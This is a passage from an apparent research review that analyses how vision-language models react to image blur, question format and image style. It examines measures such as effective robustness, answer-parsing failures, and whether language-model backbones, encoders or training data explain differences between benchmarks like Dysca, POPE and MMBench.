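When only the relevant region was blurred, the index was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and which of three benchmarks was used. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of insensitive questions fell from about 42% to 6%. So the models do react to images, and most covariate shifts, such as a change of style or brightness, affect the whole image.

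To test whether the visual encoders detect the blur, Zhang trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive. The classifiers distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models' most likely next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output contains the information but the language model often doesn't use it.

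A steady answer doesn't prove this, though. The blurred spoon may still be recognisable, or the rest of the picture may be enough to answer the question. In either case, the model is robust in the way one would want.

The error rates are consistent with both readings. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth with the lowest index and none wrong in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, which tests simple visual features, the error rate was lower in the lowest fifth (15%) than in the highest (25%). Most of the model's least sensitive answers, those with the lowest index, were therefore correct on both benchmarks.

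Insensitivity seems to depend more on the question than on how capable the model is. The larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models was no more sensitive to the blur than the smaller one. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs. Every model will look less sensitive on a benchmark that has many of these questions.

On other benchmarks, models need the image to score well. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images with their original questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. On the new questions, having the image raised scores by 16 to 45 points, depending on the model.

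Testing a model without images therefore shows whether its stable scores on a benchmark could come from ignoring them. Relative corruption error already accounts for this, because it measures each drop in score relative to how much the model gains from having the images.

### What clean accuracy predicts

Effective robustness, a measure from research on image classifiers by Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021), takes the link between accuracy and loss into account. Instead of measuring how much accuracy a model loses, it compares the model's accuracy on shifted images with what its clean accuracy would predict:

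effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is a curve fitted to a group of baseline models. Suppose models with 80% clean accuracy usually get 60% on shifted images, and models with 90% usually get 78%. A model that drops from 90% to 78% then has an effective robustness of 0, while one that drops from 80% to 65% has an effective robustness of 5, even though it loses 15 points rather than 12.

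Converting both accuracies with the probit function often turns the curve into a straight line. This function turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The table below shows what a line that passes through chance level with a slope of 0.8 implies for a two-option task.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Expected accuracy on shifted images (%) | Loss (points) |
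|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 66.3 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| 95 | 90.6 | 4.4 |
| 99 | 96.9 | 2.1 |

All six models have an effective robustness of zero, but their losses form an arch like the one for SQ. Losses rise with accuracy across the first three models and fall across the last three, so whether better models appear more fragile depends on which ones are tested. This could help explain why higher-scoring models tended to lose more on MMMU-Pro and less on MMBench. It fits MMMU-Pro better, because scores there are low enough that the loss should rise with accuracy. MMBench scores range from 85% to 91%, where the curve is almost flat.

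*VLM Robustness*, an unfinished draft published online, applies the method to more than 60 VLMs. The models chose the name of the object in a picture from five similar options, using pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and from variants of it. The VLMs' accuracies fell close to a line, above the line for visual encoders tested on their own.

Changing the backbone or the wording of the prompt left a model on the VLM line. Lowering the image resolution did too, though it reduced accuracy. The visual encoder had more effect, and VLMs that use SigLIP were more robust than those that use CLIP.

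The draft also includes a proof, for simple linear classifiers, that the slope of the line depends on how well the training data match each test set and how noisy each test set is, but not on the amount of training data. That would explain why models that differ greatly in accuracy can share a line. However, VLMs are far more complicated than linear classifiers, and the draft has not been peer reviewed.

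The same idea changes how to interpret the BenchLMM results, where GPT-4V lost more than twice as many points on art as MiniGPT4-7B. A straight line fitted to the ten models predicts most of this difference, and both models score 2 to 3 points above it. MiniGPT4-v2 is much further from the line, scoring 14 points below it.

But a line fitted to the same models can't show whether better models are more robust. The line includes any overall tendency for loss to rise or fall with accuracy, so the models' distances from it have no linear relation to accuracy. The original method avoids this by fitting the line to baseline models trained only on the clean type of image. VLMs have no obvious equivalent, since most are trained on large and varied collections of images.

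### Unreadable answers

A difference between formats could also come from the software that reads the answers. If a model writes a sentence instead of a letter, the software may record the wrong option, and the model will look sensitive to the format even if its answer was correct.

When Dysca's software can't find an option letter, it compares spelling instead, which ignores meaning. For example, "Yes, there is a sparrow on the branch" takes fewer single-character edits to become "False" than "True".

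How much the way sensitivity is measured matters depends on the size of the format gap. Dysca requires a letter as the answer to both multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, with (A) for true and (B) for false. A model that can answer with a letter in one format should usually be able to do so in the other.

Suppose all the same that a model is equally good in both formats, and that unreadable true-or-false answers earn only what guessing would. The share of unreadable answers needed to produce the whole gap is then

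1 − (corrected true-or-false score / corrected multiple-choice score)

This comes to 95% of Emu2-Chat's true-or-false answers and two thirds of those from InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B. Both models are unlikely to fail this often in one format while writing readable letters in the other. A tendency to answer "true" whatever the picture shows would explain such scores more easily.

For the steadiest models, a small share of unreadable answers would be enough to produce their SQ values. That share is 9% for GPT-4o, 7% for XComposer2-VL and 6% for GLM-4V, so the differences between their SQ values could come entirely from the software that reads the answers.

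Failure rates can be much higher than that. In Zhang's study of visual sensitivity, two Qwen models often repeated a meaningless token instead of answering the yes-or-no questions in POPE. Zhang excluded these answers because they provide no evidence of how the models use pictures. The table shows how accuracy on the 500 questions changes if the excluded answers count as guesses or as errors instead.

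| Model | Unreadable answers (%) | Accuracy if left out (%) | Accuracy if counted as guesses (%) | Accuracy if counted as wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 88 | 77 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67 | 74 | 58 | 25 |

Qwen3-VL-8B ranks above LLaVA-1.5-7B only if its unreadable answers are excluded. Excluding them can bias the comparison, since the questions a model answers readably may be easier than the rest. If the rate of unreadable answers also changed with the question format or the image, that change would look like sensitivity. ReForm-Eval avoids unreadable answers by comparing option probabilities, but this works only for models that make those probabilities available.

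## Do shared language-model backbones explain the differences that remain?

Sharing a backbone explains little of the difference in format sensitivity between the models tested on Dysca, although results from four closely related models suggest the backbone can matter a lot. Measurement effects can't account for a gap between formats as large as Emu2-Chat's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inherent biases of the language model may be one cause of such gaps. If so, VLMs with the same backbone should have similar values of SQ, the format measure. Their paper doesn't explain the differences in SC, the image-style measure.

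### How a bias learned from text could affect answers about images

Suppose a model answers "true" to a true-or-false question when the sum of two numbers is positive. One is the evidence from the picture, which is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The other is a fixed bias of +1.5 towards "true", which the backbone learned from text. The sum is 2.5 for true statements and 0.5 for false ones, so the model always answers "true" and scores 50% on a balanced test.

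If the sums are log-odds, the model gives "true" a probability of 92% when the statement is true and 62% when it is false. Both are above 50%, so the model answers "true" either way, even though it can still distinguish the two cases. Multiple choice has no "true" option, so this bias doesn't apply, and the same evidence may be enough for the model to pick out the sparrow.

Language models have biases of roughly this kind. *RBCorr* (2026) tested them on text questions and found a moderate bias towards "no" in every model on yes-or-no questions, but fairly even choices among four options. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama3.1-8B never chose the second option. A VLM that kept these biases would do worse on questions with two options than on questions with four, as many of Dysca's models do.

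The direction of the bias fits less well, because VLMs tend to prefer "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found this preference in fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on NaturalBench. Further training on preferred and rejected answers reversed it, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which ended up answering "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning. But NaturalBench pairs images that require different answers, so leaning towards "no" is also a bias. Later training can evidently change the direction of the bias, whatever the backbone contributes.

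VLMs also differ in their biases towards particular option letters, and these biases appear mainly on hard questions. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared options labelled in the usual order (ABCD) with options labelled in reverse (DCBA). On easy questions, the models chose each letter about as often as it was correct. On hard ones, one model defaulted to "A" whether it came first or last, while another favoured "C" in the usual order and "D" in reverse. InternVL2.5-8B stayed close to the correct distribution throughout.

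The arithmetic above shows why difficulty matters. If the evidence from the picture doubles to +2 and −2 while the bias stays at +1.5, the sums become 3.5 and −0.5, and the model answers both kinds of statement correctly. Better perception can therefore reduce format sensitivity even when the backbone's bias stays the same.

### Backbones in Dysca's table

The table below groups Dysca's models by backbone. The accuracies are averages over the 20 subtasks, calculated from the published results, and SQ is the published value.

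| Backbone | Model | Multiple choice (%) | True-or-false (%) | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | BLIP-2 | 83 | 76 | 166 |
| Flan-T5-XL | InstructBLIP | 84 | 76 | 271 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | InstructBLIP | 85 | 80 | 215 |
| LLaMA-7B | Otter | 62 | 64 | 427 |
| LLaMA-7B | Shikra | 77 | 62 | 441 |
| Vicuna-7B | MiniGPT-4 | 37 | 48 | 194 |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5 | 53 | 51 | 788 |
| Vicuna-7B | InstructBLIP | 89 | 64 | 1,287 |
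| Vicuna-13B | MiniGPT-4 | 52 | 50 | 758 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5 | 72 | 57 | 913 |
| Vicuna-13B | InstructBLIP | 89 | 63 | 1,252 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MiniGPT-4 | 68 | 54 | 1,345 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | 72 | 56 | 1,512 |

SQ is consistent within some backbone groups but not others. The Flan-T5 models are all below 300, the Vicuna-13B models are all above 750, and the two LLaMA-7B models are almost equal. But the Vicuna-7B models range from 194 to 1,287. LLaMA2-7B is also inconsistent, because a third model with that backbone, mPLUG-Owl2, has an SQ of only 181. It scores above 80% on most true-or-false subtasks, while the other two are close to chance.

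Thirteen of Dysca's models have exactly the same backbone as at least one other. Grouping these 13 by backbone accounts for 38% of the variance in the gap between formats, measured as the square root of SQ. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 33% on average, so knowing the backbone hardly helps predict the gap.

The close match between the LLaMA-7B models also seems to be an artifact of how Zhang and colleagues calculated SQ. After correction for chance, Otter's average accuracies in the two formats differ by 20 points and Shikra's by 45.

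Among the eight Vicuna and LLaMA2 models in the table, much of the variation in SQ comes from how well they do on multiple-choice questions. None scores above 64% on true-or-false questions, and several are at chance. If a model is guessing on true-or-false, its SQ depends only on how well it does on multiple choice. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B has a low SQ because it does badly in both formats.

InstructBLIP provides the best evidence for the backbone hypothesis. Its four versions share a visual encoder and belong to one model line, so they should differ less in training than unrelated models. The two Vicuna versions are slightly better at multiple choice, but the two Flan-T5 versions are 12 to 18 points better at true-or-false. Size makes little difference within either pair.

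The Flan-T5 versions seem to have answered the larger of the two question sets inferred earlier. That set includes style questions that appear faulty, but they are unlikely to explain the higher true-or-false scores. The comparison would still be cleaner if all four versions had answered the same questions.

GLM-4V and Emu2-Chat also share an encoder, EVA2-CLIP-E, but have different backbones. Their SQ values are 26 and 2,498, so the encoder alone can't explain Emu2-Chat's gap. This doesn't show that the backbone is the cause, because the models also differ in developer and visual training.

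The same problem affects most comparisons in the table. Models with the same backbone tend to share a developer, a training recipe and an approximate release date, and newer models are usually more accurate. Flan-T5's developers had also tuned it on a large collection of written tasks before it was connected to an image encoder. Its advantage on true-or-false questions may come from that tuning, which would make the backbone effect partly an effect of training data.

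Two backbones with the same name can be different models. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the Vicuna model in LLaVA-1.5 descends from Llama 2. InstructBLIP also uses Vicuna, but it appeared before Llama 2, so its Vicuna must be an older model.

### Backbones and image style

Backbones at first seem to explain more of the differences in sensitivity to image style. The twelve Dysca models that share the encoder EVA-CLIP ViT-G have SC values from 1.7 to 8.5, so the encoder alone does not seem to determine this sensitivity. The three Flan-T5 models have the highest values, at 6.3, 6.8 and 8.5, while the two InstructBLIP models with Vicuna have 2.5 and 2.8.

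But the fourth-highest value, 6.1, belongs to XComposer-VL, which has a different backbone, InternLM-7B. All four models were tested on the larger question set, on which SC was higher for almost every model. SC also differs by question set among the Vicuna-13B models. The two tested on the smaller set both have an SC of 2.5, while LLaVA-1.5, tested on the larger set, has 7.7.

Among the EVA-CLIP models with the larger set, only MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B has a low SC (1.7). Its accuracy is close to chance in both closed formats, so style can have little effect on it. The high SC of the Flan-T5 models is therefore weak evidence about Flan-T5 itself.

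### Training data

Visual training could determine format sensitivity more directly than the backbone does. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions about pictures but few true-or-false ones may never learn to use the picture when answering true-or-false questions. Two VLMs with the same backbone could then differ greatly, as the LLaMA2 models do.

LLaVA-1.5's training data show how varied such a mixture can be. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes 558,000 captioned images followed by 665,000 instruction examples, some synthetic and some from older question sets, as well as text-only conversations. When *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* put different backbones into LLaVA-1.5, all the resulting models, including the less accurate ones, gave multiple-choice answers in the correct format. Their shared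 training seems to have taught them the format regardless of backbone. But following the format is only part of the skill, since a model can do that by answering "A" every time.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also favour training data as an explanation. The table below lists the models they compared that have backbones of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reliability and consistency are chance-corrected averages.

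| Model | Training examples (millions) | Curation | Reliability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | over 50 (estimated) | unknown | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Cambrian 8B | 9.5 | high | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| CogVLM Chat | 2,250 | low | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (Vicuna) | 1.6 | high | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.2 | high | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-VL | 1,400 | low | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Among InternVL2, Cambrian and the two LLaVA models, reliability rises with the amount of training data. Qwen-VL and CogVLM were trained on far more data, mostly collected from the web with little cleaning, but they aren't the most reliable. Schmalfuss and colleagues infer that data quality matters as well as quantity.

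The evidence is suggestive at best. CogVLM Chat has poorly curated data but nearly matches Cambrian and clearly beats both LLaVA models. The ranking changes slightly with the measure, since LLaVA-1.5 is more consistent than LLaVA-1.6 but less reliable. The model families also differ in more than their data.

Their results also include a near swap of backbones. LLaVA-1.6 7B comes in one version with Vicuna and one with Mistral, another language model, and both have the same listed resolution, amount of training data and level of curation. The Mistral version scores higher on both consistency (0.54 versus 0.42) and corrected accuracy (0.43 versus 0.37).

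Much of the difference comes from Fashionpedia, a dataset of clothing pictures, where the Vicuna version has a consistency of 0.14 and the Mistral version 0.59. On the other six datasets the averages are 0.46 and 0.53, and on MMBench alone they are 0.60 and 0.62. So the backbone may well affect consistency, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. These averages again include the questions with changed meanings.

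### Encoders and image preprocessing

The visual encoder can affect a model's answer bias even when the backbone doesn't change. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared encoders by connecting each to the same frozen language model and training only a small connector on each dataset. With both Llama-1B and Qwen-1.5B, the paper's own encoder produced the most accurate and least answer-biased model on one benchmark. In the example at the start, a better encoder would produce this result by increasing the evidence without changing the bias. A biased answer therefore doesn't prove that the backbone is particularly biased.

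An effect of the encoder is easier to demonstrate for changes in the image, because models with the same encoder clearly shared a weakness in one of Dysca's tests. The test adds noise that Zhang and colleagues designed to mislead InstructBLIP's encoder. XComposer-VL, which uses the same encoder with a different backbone, lost 41 points, and the BLIP-2 model with Flan-T5 lost 33. Models with other encoders lost between 1 and 5 points.

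MiniGPT-v2 was an exception. It lost only 1.8 points, although Dysca's table lists it with the same encoder. Its connector, its image size or the exact version of the encoder might explain the smaller loss. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary image damage, which changed every model's score in Dysca by less than 1.6 points, whatever its encoder.

An encoder's training images may particularly affect how well a VLM handles changes in image style. Karamcheti and colleagues found that VLMs with CLIP or SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, did significantly better than VLMs with two encoders trained on images in other ways. They point out that the difference may come from the training images rather than the training method, since CLIP and SigLIP learned from internet images that include sketches, diagrams and animated graphics, which the other encoders' training data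 lacked. Those images could also make VLMs with CLIP or SigLIP less sensitive to a change from photographs to drawings, but the experiment compared average performance, not performance by style.

Preprocessing can also make models with similar backbones react differently, as LLaVA-1.5's steadiness under small shifts suggested. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are less sensitive to image damage when the original image has a higher resolution.

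Saxena and colleagues found differences between the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families that are hard to explain by their backbones, because both families use language models from the Qwen3 series. Strong pixelation lowers MMBench accuracy by 13.0 points for the InternVL3.5 models and 6.1 for the Qwen3-VL models. Strong downsampling, which discards detail by shrinking the image, lowers it by 9.7 points for InternVL3.5 and 4.9 for Qwen3-VL. The InternVL model also loses more on average than the Qwen model at both 4 and 8 billion parameters.

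The two families differ in their encoders, preprocessing and visual training, any of which could be responsible. But upsampling and elastic distortion caused heavy losses in all four families, so at least part of the problem seems common to current VLMs.

### Experiments that change only the backbone

A controlled experiment would train several VLMs the same way and change one component at a time. Researchers have built such models but have mostly compared them by accuracy.

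*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) explains why the usual design keeps the encoder frozen. If the encoder also changes during training, each model ends up with a different encoder, whose effect is mixed with that of the training. Fine-tuning the encoder can also be unstable. Karamcheti and colleagues found that doing so made their models significantly worse, especially at locating objects.

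Karamcheti and colleagues set an early standard for this kind of comparison by reproducing LLaVA-1.5 and then changing one design choice at a time, with the same random starting point and order of training examples. Their 12 benchmarks include true-or-false questions about spatial relations, yes-or-no questions about objects and multiple-choice questions about diagrams. But the pictures and facts differ along with the format, so a model's low score on one benchmark may be due to either the format or the content.

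In *LLaVA-MORE*, Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025) trained five backbones with the same encoder, data and settings. The table gives each backbone's accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions and on three multiple-choice tests.

| Backbone | POPE (%) | SEED-Bench (%) | MMBench, English (%) | MMBench, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.0 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 65.8 |
| Phi-4-3.8B | 85.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 64.2 |
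| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 85.1 | 64.1 | 72.4 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 85.1 | 63.5 | 61.3 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.8 | 64.5 | 71.9 | 65.9 |

These scores don't show that the backbone matters for multiple-choice questions in general, because the models are far apart on only one of the three multiple-choice tests. Their scores span 19.1 points on the English version of MMBench, but only 4.0 on the Chinese version and 2.3 on SEED-Bench. On POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions, the models are within 1.7 points of each other.

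The Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek models both do better on the Chinese version of MMBench than on the English one, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain their weak English scores. This gap is odd because their visual training was the same as the other models'. A problem with the prompt or with reading the answers could explain it, but the accuracies alone can't confirm this.

The POPE results also weaken the idea that a backbone's text bias carries over unchanged to the vision-language model. Five backbones from different developers reach almost the same accuracy on yes-or-no questions after the same visual training. Cocchi and colleagues update the backbone as well as the connector in the second stage of that training, so the shared data may overwrite some of the backbones' original biases, which would be less likely if the backbones were frozen.

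Cocchi and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 85.6% on POPE. The same model scores 49% on Dysca's true-or-false questions about objects. A general bias in its backbone can't fully explain the gap, since it would affect both tests. The two tests use different pictures, and Dysca asks for a letter where POPE asks for "yes" or "no". LLaVA also gets only 58% of Dysca's multiple-choice object questions right, so it may have trouble with the pictures or with Dysca's instructions in general.

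Other backbone swaps show that important changes may not show up in accuracy scores. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026) compared LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 using the same encoder, training data and training method. In visual question answering, models with newer backbones tended to solve different questions, not just more of them. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and their internal representations were more stable. Newer backbones helped little on tasks that depend mainly on seeing.

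This makes it plausible that a new backbone could change how steady a VLM is without changing its perception score much. But a model with stable internal representations may still give unstable answers, and its success on different questions doesn't show how it responds when one of them is reworded.

The effect of a backbone may also depend on the encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combined 70 visual encoders with three backbones and ranked the 210 resulting VLMs by average score. Encoders trained with language, such as those in the SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP families, were consistently near the top, but the best one depended on the backbone. If sensitivity behaves the same way, swapping backbones could affect it differently for different encoders.

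### A test of the competing explanations

An experiment to settle the question would have to vary the backbone, the encoder and the training data independently. Four backbones, two frozen encoders and two sets of instruction data make 16 combinations. The two sets could contain the same facts about the same pictures, one using only multiple-choice questions and the other using both multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Training each combination three times from different random starting points would show how much models differ by chance. This would require 48 models, far fewer than the 210 that researchers have already trained to compare encoders.

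Every model would then answer questions about the same facts in both formats, with equal numbers of true and false statements and correct answers spread evenly across the option letters. The evaluators would record each answer and the probability of each option. They would also measure each backbone's preference for "true" on text questions before visual training.

If the backbone hypothesis is right, models with the same backbone should have similar format gaps, whatever their encoder and training data. The backbones most biased toward answering "true" on text should also produce the VLMs most biased toward it on images. If the gap instead shrinks for all four backbones once the training data include true-or-false questions, the data are the better explanation.

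The recorded probabilities can also be used to check whether bias explains the gap. In the example with sums of 2.5 and 0.5, the bias is the average over a balanced test, 1.5. Subtracting it leaves +1 and −1, and the model gets both kinds of statement right. If the same correction, estimated on half of the questions, closed most of the gap on the other half, the model had recognised the pictures. If the gap remained, the problem would be in how the model uses the picture in that format.

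To test image style, the evaluators would redraw the same pictures in different styles and have people confirm that the right answers still hold. If sensitivity varied with the encoder in the same way across all four backbones, that would suggest the encoder was responsible. To separate steadiness from accuracy, they would also need to compare models with similar scores on the original pictures, or at least account for how a model's original accuracy limits the change it can show.
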